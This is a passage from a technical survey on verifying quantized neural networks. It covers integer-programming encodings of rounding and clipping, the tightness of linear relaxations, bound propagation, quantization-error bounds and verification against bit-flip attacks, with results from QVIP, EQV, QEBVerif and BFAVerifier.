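The last tests in a binary search for the largest robust radius tend to be the hardest, because the search has to settle both that radius and the one just above it. Radii further away are easier to settle, since robustness is easy to prove at much smaller radii and counterexamples are plentiful at much larger ones. On a 6-bit network with 100 hidden neurons, QVIP settled 97% of the cases at radius 2, 28% at radius 10 and 92% at radius 30, with a two-hour limit per case.

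Zhang and colleagues ran the search on 100 images of handwritten digits, for a 6-bit and a 4-bit version of a network with 64 hidden neurons. Each search was limited to two hours, and the starting radius and the step were both 10.

| Precision | Searches completed | Average time | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 68 of 100 | 1,042 seconds | 9 |
| 4 bits | 59 of 100 | 1,007 seconds | 5 |

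Pixels range from 0 to 255, so these radii are about 3.5% and 2% of full brightness.

The averages cover only the completed searches, and the missing images are unlikely to be a random sample. Images with a large radius need proofs over larger regions, so the averages may well be too low. The two averages also rest on different sets of images. Still, the ranking looks fairly reliable. For the two networks to tie, if the 32 unsolved images at 6 bits also averaged 9, the 41 unsolved images at 4 bits would have to average about 15, three times the average of the solved ones. The test used images that the 6-bit network classifies correctly, which may favour it slightly. The paper acknowledges that a larger and more varied set of images would make the comparison more convincing.

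### How far a quantized network can stray from the original

The same constraints can compare two networks. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, check whether a quantized network's output stays within a given distance ε of the original network's output for every input in a region. They compare only the outputs for the predicted class.

QEBVerif encodes the quantized network and the original in one MILP. It uses the rounding and clipping constraints of Mistry and colleagues for the quantized network, and a standard encoding of ReLU with real-valued variables for the original. The two networks share input variables, so the solver compares them on the same image. Their inputs still differ slightly, because the original receives each 8-bit pixel divided by 255, while the quantized network's fixed-point format represents the pixel divided by 256.

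Let D be the quantized output, converted to a real number, minus the original output. A counterexample needs |D| ≥ ε, meaning that D is at least ε or at most −ε. This is again a choice between two cases. QEBVerif introduces η = max(D, 0) with one binary variable v:

η ≥ 0

η ≥ D

η ≤ M·v

η ≤ D + M·(1 − v)

The absolute value of D is then 2η − D, so the last constraint is 2η − D ≥ ε. If D = 0.3, then η = 0.3 and 2η − D = 0.3. If D = −0.3, then η = 0 and 2η − D is again 0.3. Without the two upper limits on η, the solver could raise η freely and report a large error where there is none.

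In the paper's small example, with 4-bit values and two inputs, the largest error within radius 1 of (9, 6) is 0.067. It would be 0.044 if only the weights were quantized and the layer outputs kept full precision.

Zhang and colleagues tested QEBVerif on one collision avoidance network and four digit classifiers, each quantized to 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, with a limit of one hour per task. QEBVerif first propagates bounds on the differences between the original and quantized networks, then passes only the tasks this fails to prove to the solver. Bound propagation alone proved 60.19% of the tasks, and adding the MILP raised the share settled to 85.67%. QEBVerif settled 88.59%, or 79 more tasks, when the solver was also given the ranges that bound propagation had found for the differences between corresponding hidden neurons. These ranges link the two networks at every layer, whereas the MILP otherwise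 connects them only at the input and the final comparison. The ranges did not help in every case, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because of Gurobi's internal heuristics.

An error bound of this kind does not by itself extend a robustness proof from the original network to the quantized one. If the original network scores the predicted class at least 2ε above every other class, the quantized network predicts the same class as long as every output changes by less than ε. If only the predicted class's output has a bound, another class could still score higher. Extending the proof therefore requires running the check for each output, which the encoding allows.

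### Weights with flipped bits

The encoding has been linear so far because the weights are constants. They stop being constants if an attacker can alter them. A technique called Rowhammer can flip bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing a neighbouring row. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the top bit turns 85 into −43. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks whether any such change to a single weight or bias could alter the result for some input in a region.

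A stored weight has only a few possible altered values. A 4-bit weight of −1, stored as 1111, becomes 7, −5, −3 or −2 when one bit flips. BFAVerifier gives each possibility a binary variable δ and writes the weight as

w = −1 + 8δ₁ − 4δ₂ − 2δ₃ − δ₄

The δ variables of all the suspect parameters must add up to 1, so the solver alters exactly one parameter in one way. An 8-bit weight can take 8 altered values if one bit can flip, and 162 if up to four can.

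The formula for w is linear, but the neuron multiplies w by the output x of an earlier neuron, which is also a variable. This creates products such as δ₁·x. The paper substitutes the new expression for the weight and does not spell out how to handle the products. A standard device makes them linear. If x lies between 0 and U, replace δ·x with a new variable p and require

0 ≤ p ≤ U·δ

x − U·(1 − δ) ≤ p ≤ x

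The first line forces p = 0 when δ = 0, and the second forces p = x when δ = 1, so p always equals δ·x. The neuron's term then becomes −x + 8p₁ − 4p₂ − 2p₃ − p₄. This encoding depends on δ being 0 or 1. If the weight could vary continuously, no finite set of linear constraints like these would represent its product with x exactly. Biases don't need this encoding because the neuron only adds them.

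In the paper's example, this weight connects a neuron with the value 1 to the second of two outputs, and its scale is 1/7. The outputs are 0 and −0.143, so the network predicts class 1. Flipping the weight's top bit changes it from −1 to 7, which raises the second output to 1 and changes the prediction to class 2.

A single program covering all possible flips in a network with over a hundred thousand parameters would be enormous. BFAVerifier therefore first uses bound propagation to identify the parameters whose flips are harmless, usually more than 99% of them, and encodes only the rest. The networks it verifies are also simpler than those in the previous sections, because only the parameters are quantized and the arithmetic runs in floating point, without rounding or clipping between layers. The product constraints would work just as well before the rounding constraints of a fully quantized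 network, but this combination would need its own tests.

Zhang and colleagues selected cases that were safe before any attack and gave BFAVerifier an hour for each. On collision avoidance networks, it settled 147 of 165 tasks and ran out of time on the other 18. It proved that the safety property would survive an attack in only 14 of the 147. In the other 133, altering a single parameter was enough to break the property. The tool also settled all 2,160 tasks on small digit classifiers. For 120 of these tasks, the network had 8-bit weights and the attacker could flip one bit but not change the image. BFAVerifier found a successful attack in 69 of them.

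Results were better on wider networks. For two digit classifiers with three and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the reported counts add up to 612 proofs, 20 successful attacks and 88 timeouts in 720 tasks. The paper also reports that all 360 tasks were solved for the smaller classifier, which cannot be right, since it lists 34 timeouts among them. Bound propagation produced 592 of the proofs. The integer program settled only 40 more tasks, 20 of them by finding attacks, which bound propagation cannot do.

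## How tight the linear relaxations are

Two exact encodings of a network describe the same input-output pairs, but a solver may take seconds on one and hours on the other. One reason is that their linear relaxations can differ widely in tightness, and the relaxation determines how early branch and bound can discard a case.

### The relaxation of QVIP's encoding

Let x be a neuron's scaled sum and y its output, between 0 and ub. In the relaxation, the binaries v₁, …, v_k become fractions that add up to 1. QVIP's upper limit on x multiplies each binary by the upper end of its step. For every step but the last, this end is the step's value plus 0.5. Since y is the sum of the step values times their binaries, the upper limit is y + 0.5, apart from a correction for the last step, whose end is M. The lower limit works the same way. Leaving out the small ε for the strict inequality, the relaxation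 is

x ≤ y + 0.5 + (M − ub − 0.5)·v_k

x ≥ y − 0.5 − (M − 0.5)·v₁

The binaries between the first and the last have dropped out. If v₁ and v_k are 0, what remains reduces to y − 0.5 ≤ x ≤ y + 0.5, the same strip that the two rounding inequalities give without any binaries.

M loosens the relaxation at the lowest and highest output values. On the input (10, 2), the first hidden neuron of the example network has a sum x of 3.125 and a true output of 3. With M = 162, the relaxation also allows v₁ = 0.3 and v₆₄ = 0.7, which makes the output 44.1. The lower limit on x is then 44.1 − 0.5 − 161.5 · 0.3 = −4.85, and 3.125 satisfies it.

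Computed bounds repair this. If the sum is known to lie between L and U, one can use L in place of −M and U in place of M, and delete the steps that the neuron cannot reach. The table shows which outputs the relaxation then allows at the sum 3.125:

| Limits on the sum | Source of the limits | Relaxed output |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 1,000 | M = 1,000 | 0.17 to 59.48 |
| −162 to 162 | M = 162 | 1.02 to 46.34 |
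| −78.75 to 35.4375 | all possible inputs | 2.63 to 25.30 |
| −4.125 to 7.875 | radius 4 around (10, 2) | 2.63 to 4.99 |
| 1.3125 to 4.9375 | radius 1 around (10, 2) | 2.63 to 3.63 |

At radius 1 the neuron never clips, so only the strip is left. At radius 4 it can still output 0, so some looseness remains. Deleting the unreachable steps is not enough. Keeping only the outputs 0 to 8 at radius 4 but leaving M = 162 as the coefficient of v₁ still lets the relaxed output reach 7.79.

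Even the strip leaves slack, which accumulates from layer to layer. With the input fixed at (10, 2), the network outputs (8, 10) and predicts class 2. The strips allow hidden values of 2.625 and 17.625 instead of 3 and 17. These values give the output neurons sums of about 9.05 and 9.84, and their strips allow outputs of 9.55 and 9.34. The relaxation therefore allows class 1 to win, a counterexample that the network doesn't have. For a single input, the solver removes it at once because 3 is the only integer between 2.625 and 3.625, but it has no such shortcut over a whole region. The slack is larger in a wider network. If 100 neurons feed into a neuron through real-valued weights of average size 0.1, half a step of error in each can shift its sum by 5 steps.

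### What the extra binaries contribute

The first hidden neuron can be encoded for all possible inputs with a single binary variable a. After division by 16, this encoding's lower limit on the sum is x ≥ y − 0.5 − 78.25·a, where a is at most 1 − y/35. QVIP's encoding with computed limits gives x ≥ y − 0.5 − 78.25·v₁, where v₁ is also at most 1 − y/35 because the other steps have values of at most 35. The lower limits are identical, and so are the upper limits when ε = 1/16. In the linear relaxation, QVIP's 36 binaries then exclude no combination of inputs and output that the single binary allows.

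Mistry and colleagues and EQV encode the clip as a separate maximum and minimum. This loosens the relaxation only slightly if each big-M constant comes from computed bounds. At the sum 3.125, the maximum relaxed output rises from 25.30 to 25.37. If every constant is 1,000, however, setting the binaries to 0.5 makes nearly all the big-M constraints inactive, and the output can be anything from 0 to 63.

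The extra binaries can even slow the search. Suppose the solver branches on v₄, the binary for output 3. In the branch v₄ = 0, the fractions v₃ = v₅ = 0.5 still give y = 3 and allow sums from 2.5 to 3.5, so the relaxation has not shrunk. Branching on the output, with y ≤ 3 in one branch and y ≥ 4 in the other, does remove fractional solutions. The solver can do this because QVIP's outputs are also integer variables, but it has to select them from among many binaries.

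### The convex hull of a step function

The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages. No linear relaxation can be smaller.

For the first hidden neuron at radius 4, the staircase runs from the sum −4.125 to the sum 7.875. Its hull has five corners, at (sum, output) = (−4.125, 0), (0.5, 0), (7.5, 7), (7.875, 8) and (7.5, 8). With the correct limits, QVIP's relaxation is exactly this hull. Its constraints place the sum x between the weighted average of the steps' lower ends and that of their upper ends, so each allowed pair of sum and output (x, y) is a weighted average of points chosen one from each step.

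No further linear constraint on x and y alone can tighten the relaxation. But x is a sum of several inputs, each with its own range, and the relaxation relates the output only to that sum. At radius 4, the sum at the corner (14, 6) of the input region is 0.375, so the output is 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to 3.10. This is because it averages over other inputs with low and high sums, although a corner of the region is not an average of other points in it. The convex hull over the two inputs and the output would allow only 0 there.

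### One pair of inequalities for every subset of inputs

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022) describe this larger hull for staircase functions in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*. They define a staircase function as one in which each piece is either flat or rises with one common slope, which covers both quantized activations and ReLU.

For flat steps, their inequalities take a simple form. Choose any subset J of the neuron's inputs, and let S be the part of the weighted sum that comes from J. For each step i, let lo_i and hi_i be the smallest and largest values of S among the inputs that put the neuron on that step. Then

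lo₁v₁ + … + lo_k·v_k ≤ S ≤ hi₁v₁ + … + hi_k·v_k

The inequalities hold for every real input-output pair because one binary is 1 and they reduce to the limits for that step. If J contains all inputs, lo_i and hi_i are the ends of the step, and the inequalities are the pair QVIP uses. Adding the pairs for all other subsets gives the convex hull of the neuron's inputs, output and binaries, and the binaries are whole numbers at every corner of this relaxation.

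The example neuron shows the effect. Let J contain only the second input, so S = −20x₂/16 = −1.25x₂. On the step for output 0, x₂ can be as large as 6, so S can be as low as −7.5. To output t ≥ 1, the neuron needs a sum of at least t − 0.5, and since x₁ is at most 14, S must be at least t − 8.375. The lower inequality becomes

−1.25x₂ ≥ y − 8.375 + 0.875·v₁

At (14, 6) this gives y ≤ 0.875·(1 − v₁). Every step after the first has a value of at least 1, so y ≥ 1 − v₁ as well. Both bounds can hold only if v₁ = 1 and y = 0, so one inequality removes the whole error at this corner.

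These inequalities generally refer to individual steps, which gives QVIP's binary variables a use they don't have in the basic encoding. But the inequalities are difficult to use because there can be so many of them. A neuron with 784 inputs has 2^784 subsets of inputs, or about 10^236, and Anh-Nguyen and Huchette note that even two-step functions can require exponentially many inequalities.

The standard remedy is to generate inequalities on demand. The solver starts with a few, solves the relaxation and passes the fractional solution to a separation procedure, which either finds an inequality that the solution violates or proves that none exists. If the procedure finds one, the solver adds it and solves the relaxation again.

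Finding a violated inequality requires choosing a subset of inputs and a subset of steps together. Once the steps are chosen, each input can be decided separately by comparing two values. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette let the choice of steps be fractional, which turns the search into a series of knapsack problems with divisible items. A greedy method solves these, starting each one from the previous solution. A fractional step can then be rounded because the objective is concave, so if the objective is negative with one fractional step, it stays negative for at least one of the roundings to 0 or 1. For n inputs and k steps, the time grows as n·log n + max(k, n), mostly for sorting the inputs. A general linear programming solver could need up to n²k² operations per iteration.

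Like the encoding of Li and colleagues, this formulation includes both endpoints of every step, so it is exact only with QVIP's ε. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's observation that ties have measure zero holds only for real-valued inputs.

### How much the stronger inequalities helped

Anh-Nguyen and Huchette tested their inequalities on four networks that classify digits, each with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and activations of 2 to 5 bits (4 to 32 steps). Their baseline, which they call a big-M formulation, has the same form as QVIP's encoding for flat steps, but takes the outer ends from computed bounds. The comparison thus shows how much the inequalities add once those bounds have corrected the ends.

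They first solved only the relaxations on 150 images per network and radius, which gives a fast but incomplete verifier. Each row of the table combines the results for all four networks, so it covers 600 tasks. DeepPoly is the bound propagation method that supplied the limits. The radii are rounded and given in units of 1/255 of full brightness.

| Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by the baseline relaxation | Proved with the extra inequalities |
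|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 522 | 566 | 567 |
| 4 | 302 | 501 | 504 |
| 6 | 40 | 339 | 347 |
| 8 | 1 | 113 | 136 |

The baseline relaxation proved 1,519 tasks, compared with 865 for DeepPoly alone. Adding the extra inequalities proved another 35, mostly at the largest radius and for the 4-bit and 5-bit networks. The average time per image was about 1.1 seconds without these inequalities and between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds with them.

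The extra inequalities made less difference in exact verification. With ten images per setting and time limits of two or three minutes, both formulations finished only on the 2-bit network at the smallest radius. There, the inequalities reduced the average number of branch-and-bound nodes from 3,926 to 2,984, but Gurobi took 2.84 seconds either way, and the separation procedure added 1.14 seconds. Every run in the other five settings timed out. The stronger formulation left slightly smaller gaps in these settings, such as 9.3% instead of 11.4%, but the differences are well within the variation between images. The tables for exact verification do not support the paper's conclusion that the stronger formulation is faster in most instances.

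### Single-bit networks

Both steps of a single-bit neuron are end steps, with no strip in the middle, so the relaxation depends entirely on the big-M terms. Kim and Luedtke measured how loose this relaxation is on nine digit classifiers with two to four hidden layers. They maximized the score of a rival class minus that of the correct class, and compared the relaxation's optimum with the best value the network can actually reach. The average gap was between 116% and 180% of the largest score difference that any combination of last-layer values could produce, so the relaxation proves almost nothing before branching.

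Kim and Luedtke's first improvement is a linear objective that covers all nine rival classes in one program, instead of a separate program for each. They introduce a binary z_t for each rival class t, exactly one of which must be 1, and a variable v_ti for the product of z_t and the output h_i of neuron i in the last hidden layer. The constraints are v_ti ≤ z_t and, for each neuron i, Σ_t v_ti = h_i. The products for every rival except the chosen one are then 0, so the chosen rival's products must equal the neuron outputs. This makes the score difference for the chosen rival linear in these variables. Solving one program instead of nine was 3.3 to 6.5 times as fast on average, depending on the network.

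The second improvement is a set of inequalities that they derive one layer at a time, in two stages:

- **Fixing neurons.** For each neuron, they maximize and minimize the weighted sum over the values that the previous layer can take. If the sum stays on one side of the threshold, the neuron's output is constant and its binary disappears.
- **Linking pairs.** For two neurons i and k in the same layer, they require neuron k to be on and maximize the sum of neuron i. If it stays below the threshold, the two can never be on together, and h_i + h_k ≤ 1 is valid. Similar tests show that one neuron implies another, or that at least one of the two is on.

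Each pair test is a small integer program that covers a single layer and has no big-M constraints. To save time, Kim and Luedtke try the most promising pairs first and stop after 100 failures in a row.

They also tested the single-neuron hull inequalities of Han and Gómez, the single-bit counterpart of the subset inequalities above. The table gives averages over 445 tasks that limit the total change across all pixels. For tasks that reached the one-hour limit, the averages include the time and nodes used up to that point.

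| Formulation | Solved | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program with the new objective | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| with single-neuron hull inequalities | 370 | 259 s | 9,501 |
| with fixed neurons | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
| with fixed neurons and linked pairs | 431 | 26 s | 7 |

On the largest network, with four hidden layers, fixing neurons reduced the gap from 180% to 109%, and linking pairs reduced it to 14%. The largest perturbation for which the solver could prove robustness rose from an average of 2.17 to 3.88, where 1 is the full brightness range of one pixel.

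When the perturbation instead limited how much each pixel could change, as in the QVIP and EQV experiments, fixing neurons no longer helped. The average time on 49 tasks was 101 seconds with fixing and 99 seconds without it. Linking pairs still cut the time to 45 seconds and raised the number of solved tasks from 38 to 44.

The hull inequalities did not speed up verification in any of these experiments. This may be partly because Kim and Luedtke could not apply them to the first hidden layer, whose inputs are not binary. They therefore also tested smaller networks on black-and-white images. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons and a change of one pixel, the hull inequalities lowered the optimum of the relaxation from 80.7 to 15.9 but increased the time from 4.5 to 8.6 seconds. With two such layers and a change of two pixels, the time rose from 29 to 1,348 seconds. A tighter relaxation speeds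 up verification only if exploring fewer nodes saves more time than the additional constraints add.

### What would carry over to more bits

The new objective only requires replacing v_ti ≤ z_t with v_ti ≤ U·z_t, where U is the neuron's largest output. It applies directly to networks whose last layer is neither rounded nor clipped, as in the model of Debbas and colleagues. In the networks that QVIP verifies, the scores are also rounded and clipped, so the difference between scores is not linear in the last hidden layer's outputs, and the products would have to include the output neurons as well.

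A multi-bit neuron seldom has a constant output over the whole region, so the aim is to narrow its range instead of fixing its output. Every value removed from the range tightens the end terms, and showing that the neuron never clips removes those terms entirely.

Linked pairs also occur among multi-bit neurons. At radius 1 around (10, 2), the hidden neurons of the example network output 1 to 5 and 15 to 20, so bounding them separately allows their sum to reach 25. Their weighted sums add up to (33x₁ − 3x₂)/16, which is at most 22.5. Rounding adds at most half a step to each, so the outputs add up to at most 23.5, and therefore at most 23 because they are integers. The input (11, 1) reaches this value. The strips in the relaxation already imply the limit of 23.5, so the new inequality tightens the bound by only half a step.

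This suggests that the gains would be smaller than in single-bit networks, where the basic relaxation has no strip. Pair inequalities should help most where both neurons may clip, since the relaxation is weakest there. There are also more candidate inequalities to consider, because useful ones for a multi-bit pair could have many different coefficients and limits.

### EQV against QVIP

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* compares the two kinds of encoding by running time. It used 100 test images per radius and a limit of 300 seconds per image, and counted each timeout as 300 seconds. The EQV column below is for its plain ILP, without the full tool's bound propagation and counterexample search.

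| Hidden layers | Radius | QVIP: total time (timeouts) | EQV's plain ILP: total time (timeouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 neurons | 4 | 11,751 s (30) | 332 s (0) |
| One of 100 neurons | 8 | 30,000 s (100) | 2,598 s (7) |
| One of 100 neurons | 12 | 29,512 s (98) | 10,640 s (31) |
| One of 100 neurons | 16 | 28,946 s (96) | 18,925 s (57) |
| Two of 100 neurons | 4 | 30,000 s (100) | 4,039 s (7) |
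| Two of 100 neurons | 8 | 30,000 s (100) | 25,121 s (77) |

On the smaller network at radius 4, EQV's ILP was 35 times as fast. On the larger network, QVIP did not settle any cases at any radius, but EQV's ILP also failed on 98 of 100 images at radii 12 and 16.

The authors attribute the advantage to avoiding QVIP's piecewise constraints, but they warn that the comparison is only for reference. QVIP does not support PyTorch's quantization scheme, so the two tools verified networks with the same architecture but somewhat different weights and arithmetic, and one set may have been harder to verify. The network with two hidden layers was also larger than any in QVIP's original evaluation. Poor use of QVIP is unlikely to explain the advantage, since Yedi Zhang, the first author of the QVIP paper, also co-wrote this one.

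The result is consistent with the analysis of the relaxations but does not confirm it. Zhang and colleagues compute ranges before calling the solver, and EQV's plain ILP does not, so QVIP had an advantage in tightness but still performed worse. With good limits, the two relaxations are almost equally tight, so the size of the program is the likelier cause. For 110 neurons with 8-bit outputs, QVIP's encoding has up to 28,160 binary variables before it removes any, and EQV's has 440. The solver has to process the larger program at every node of its search. Running both encodings on one network with the same ranges would separate the effect of program size from the difference in quantization.

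## Bound propagation through rounding and clipping

The relaxations in the previous section are only as tight as the ranges they start from. Bound propagation computes these ranges before the solver starts. Layer by layer, it gives each neuron an interval that contains its value for every input in the region. Sometimes the output intervals already prove the property, so no solver is needed.

### Intervals

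If each input of a neuron has a known range, the weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. It is smallest in the opposite case. Rounding and clipping are monotone, meaning that a larger sum never gives a smaller output, so rounding and clipping the two ends of the sum's range gives the bounds on the output. This step does not loosen the bounds, however ties are rounded.

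Arithmetic that wraps around isn't monotone. In a signed 8-bit register, the sums from 120 to 140 become 120 to 127 and −128 to −116. The wrapped endpoints, 120 and −116, don't enclose the other wrapped values.

Zhang and colleagues propagate intervals through the example network at radius 4 around (10, 2), where the inputs run from 6 to 14 and from 0 to 6. The first hidden neuron's sum is at least (9·6 − 20·6)/16 = −4.125 and at most (9·14 − 20·0)/16 = 7.875, so its output lies between 0 and 8. The other neurons work the same way:

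| Neuron | Range of the sum | Range of the output | Binaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | −4.125 to 7.875 | 0 to 8 | 9 |
| Second hidden | 9 to 27.375 | 9 to 27 | 19 |
| First output | −0.375 to 16.875 | 0 to 17 | 18 |
| Second output | 3.9375 to 18.3125 | 4 to 18 | 15 |

QVIP needs one binary variable for each output value that remains possible, so the total falls from 256 to 61, or to 25 at radius 1. If a neuron's whole range lies at or beyond one end of the format, QVIP replaces its output with a constant.

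The hidden ranges in the table are exact because the two inputs vary independently. The output ranges are too wide. Running the network on all 63 inputs gives 3 to 17 for the first output and 5 to 16 for the second. The lower end of the first output's sum, −0.375, would require the hidden neurons to output 8 and 9 on the same input, but the first outputs 8 only on (14, 0), where the second outputs 21. Interval propagation does not track such dependencies, and the error tends to grow with each layer.

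Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of intervals on a 6-bit digit classifier with 64 hidden neurons. They used 100 correctly classified images and seven radii from 1 to 30, which gave 700 input regions, and ran QVIP on each region with and without intervals, with a limit of two hours per run. The intervals greatly reduced the number of binary variables and constraint terms, and shortened the verification time. The reduction in size was smaller at larger radii, where the ranges are wider, but the time savings remained significant because large regions often contain counterexamples that the solver finds quickly.

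Intervals sped up only some of the solved tasks. The share they sped up fell as the radius grew, although it could rise among the robust cases and among the non-robust cases taken separately. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing number of non-robust cases. This explanation holds only if intervals speed up non-robust cases, where a counterexample exists, less often than robust cases, where the solver has to find a proof.

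### Linear bounds

Bounding a neuron by linear functions instead of two numbers keeps some of the dependencies. DeepPoly, a method for real-valued networks, gives each neuron a lower and an upper linear function of the neurons before it. It then replaces those neurons with their own linear bounds, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain, and only then inserts the input ranges.

*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* extends this kind of analysis to EQV's layers with two additions. Rounding moves a value by at most half a unit, so EQV lowers the lower function by 0.5 (less the small ε for ties) and raises the upper one by 0.5. Clipping becomes two ReLUs:

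c = lb + ReLU(r − lb)

y = ub − ReLU(ub − c)

With limits of 0 and 63, the value r = 70 gives c = 70 and y = 63 − 0 = 63, while r = 40 gives c = 40 and y = 63 − 23 = 40. Researchers have spent years refining linear bounds for ReLU, and this rewriting lets EQV use the implementation of those bounds in Marabou, an existing verifier for real-valued networks.

Neither intervals nor linear bounds are always better. In the example network, class 2 certainly wins if the second output neuron's sum exceeds the first's by at least 1, because the rounded outputs then differ by at least 1 as well. Call this difference the lead. With hidden values h₁ and h₂, it equals (25h₁ − 3h₂)/16. The interval method inserts the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂. The linear method inserts the formulas for the hidden neurons and subtracts the largest possible effect of rounding, which gives (153x₁ − 551x₂)/256 − 0.875.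 Here are the smallest leads that the two methods can guarantee in two regions, neither of which contains an input that the network assigns to class 1:

| Region | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ from 9 to 11, x₂ from 1 to 2 | 1.125 | 0.199 |
| x₁ from 7 to 14, x₂ from 0 to 1 | 0.5625 | 1.156 |

Intervals prove only the first region safe, and linear bounds prove only the second. In the small region, the half units for rounding loosen the linear bounds more than tracking dependencies tightens them. In the larger region, ignoring the dependencies loosens the bounds more than the half units do. A tool with only one of these methods would have to answer "unknown" for one of the two regions. Using both methods and keeping the better result proves both regions safe, but both methods fail on some other safe regions. Intervals could not prove the first region safe in the first section,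 where they bounded each output separately, but they can when they bound the difference between the outputs.

### What bounds and gradient search add to EQV

When bounds cannot settle a case, EQV passes it to its integer program, together with the ranges. A third component looks for counterexamples by following gradients. The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input shows how to change each pixel to raise a rival class's score. A standard attack on real-valued networks takes repeated small steps in that direction while staying inside the allowed region.

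Rounding gets in the way because its output stays constant between jumps, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere and the gradient vanishes. Leaving rounding out restores the gradient, but then the hidden values drift away from those of the quantized network, and the drift accumulates from layer to layer. EQV instead replaces each rounding step with

round(x) + x − copy(x)

where copy(x) has the same value as x but counts as a constant when the software computes derivatives. The last two terms cancel, so the value is still round(x), but the derivative is 1. The search therefore sees the correct hidden values and also has a direction to follow. It can't prove anything, but running the quantized network once confirms any counterexample it finds.

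The paper tests each component's contribution under the same conditions as in its comparison with QVIP (100 images per radius, 300 seconds each). CNN1 has a convolutional layer with four channels, a pooling layer and ten outputs, and CNN2 is the same with two channels. The other networks are fully connected. The table gives the number of timeouts:

| Network | Radius | Plain ILP | With bounds | With bounds and search |
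|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 4 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN1 | 16 | 46 | 11 | 10 |
| CNN2 | 4 | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| CNN2 | 16 | 93 | 55 | 21 |
| One hidden layer of 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hidden layer of 100 | 16 | 57 | 60 | 15 |
| Two hidden layers of 256 | 4 | 67 | 11 | 10 |
| Two hidden layers of 256 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 50 |
| Three hidden layers of 100 | 4 | 95 | 8 | 5 |
| Three hidden layers of 100 | 16 | 99 | 99 | 54 |

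At radius 4, most of the improvement comes from the bounds. On CNN1, they remove all 94 timeouts and cut the total time from 28,235 to 222 seconds. At radius 16, they do not help on the fully connected networks, and they add a few timeouts on the smallest one. The search then resolves 45 to 49 more images per network.

This is because the two components serve opposite purposes. Bounds are good at proving robustness, and most images are robust at radius 4. On the network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, EQV proves 96% of the images robust at that radius and finds counterexamples for 2%. At radius 16, it proves 33% robust and finds counterexamples for 57%.

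The convolutional networks are an exception, since bounds still help them at radius 16. EQV proves only 11 images robust for CNN1 at this radius, even with 30 minutes per image, but bounds remove 35 timeouts. The bounds must therefore also help the solver find counterexamples, presumably because smaller ranges leave it fewer cases to search. The paper does not explain why convolutional networks benefit more. The reason may be that each neuron in their first layer depends on only 16 pixels instead of 784, so its sum varies less.

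The cases EQV leaves unsettled are hard. Raising the time limit from 5 to 30 minutes gave only marginal improvements, and running the plain ILP and the version with bounds on 20 threads improved them by less than 10%. On the largest network, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, EQV settled nearly 88% of the images at radius 4 within 30 minutes but only 22% at radius 16, all of them by finding counterexamples.

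### Bounds on the quantization error

QEBVerif bounds how far a quantized network's output can differ from the original's by propagating the difference between the two networks. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the ranges gives looser bounds, because it ignores that both networks receive the same image and their outputs rise and fall together.

For one neuron, let w be the original weights and w̃ the quantized ones, both as real numbers, and let x be the previous layer's original outputs and δ the differences on that layer. The difference between the two weighted sums is then

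Σ w̃·δ + Σ (w̃ − w)·x + the difference in biases

plus or minus half an output step for rounding. The first term passes on the error from earlier layers, and the second adds the error of the weights. The activation step has to cover many combinations, since the original neuron may be always on, always off or either, and the quantized one can be in six different situations relative to its two clipping limits. That makes 18 cases, compared with 9 for two ordinary ReLU networks.

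Zhang and colleagues work through an example network with two inputs and 4-bit values at radius 3. The first hidden neuron's difference lies between −0.194 and 0.133, and rounding alone accounts for 0.125 in each direction. The output difference lies between −0.245 and 0.118. Subtracting the two networks' ranges would give −0.354 to 0.330, almost twice as wide.

A second version of QEBVerif replaces the intervals with linear functions in the style of DeepPoly, again with half a unit added for rounding. It is slower and usually tighter, but the results depend strongly on precision. On a collision avoidance network at radius 3, Zhang and colleagues tested 25 tasks with allowed errors from 0.05 to 0.4:

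| Bits | Proved by subtracting ranges | Proved by intervals on the difference | Proved by linear bounds on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

At 4 bits, linear bounds proved none of the tasks. Hidden values then have only two fractional bits, so half a rounding step is 0.125, and this slack can build up across the network's six hidden layers. At 10 bits, half a step is about 0.002, and linear bounds proved every task. On digit classifiers, linear bounds were at least as good as the alternatives at every precision, but they weakened as the networks grew. They proved 136 of 150 tasks for an 8-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. For one with four layers of 1,024 neurons, they proved 27 and needed more than four minutes per task.

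### One zonotope step for rounding and clipping

Debbas and colleagues bound the same error with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

v + Mε, where every entry of ε lies between −1 and 1.

The vector v is the centre of the set. The entries of ε, called noise symbols, represent independent sources of uncertainty, and the matrix M determines how strongly each neuron depends on each symbol. Neurons that share a symbol vary together, so a zonotope can represent dependencies between them.

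At radius 4 in the example network, the inputs are x₁ = 10 + 4ε₁ and x₂ = 3 + 3ε₂. The sums of the two hidden neurons are

1.875 + 2.25ε₁ − 3.75ε₂

18.1875 + 6ε₁ + 3.1875ε₂

Adding and subtracting the absolute values of the coefficients gives the same ranges as before, −4.125 to 7.875 and 9 to 27.375. A weighted sum of zonotopes is again a zonotope, so this part is exact. Only rounding and clipping need an approximation, and Debbas and colleagues treat them together. They enclose the staircase in a sloping strip,

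y = λx + μ + e·ε_new

where x is the sum, y the output, and ε_new a new noise symbol that covers the error. There are six cases, depending on where the range of the sum lies relative to the two clipping limits:

- If the whole range is below the lower limit or above the upper one, the output is constant. These are two cases, and neither needs a new symbol.
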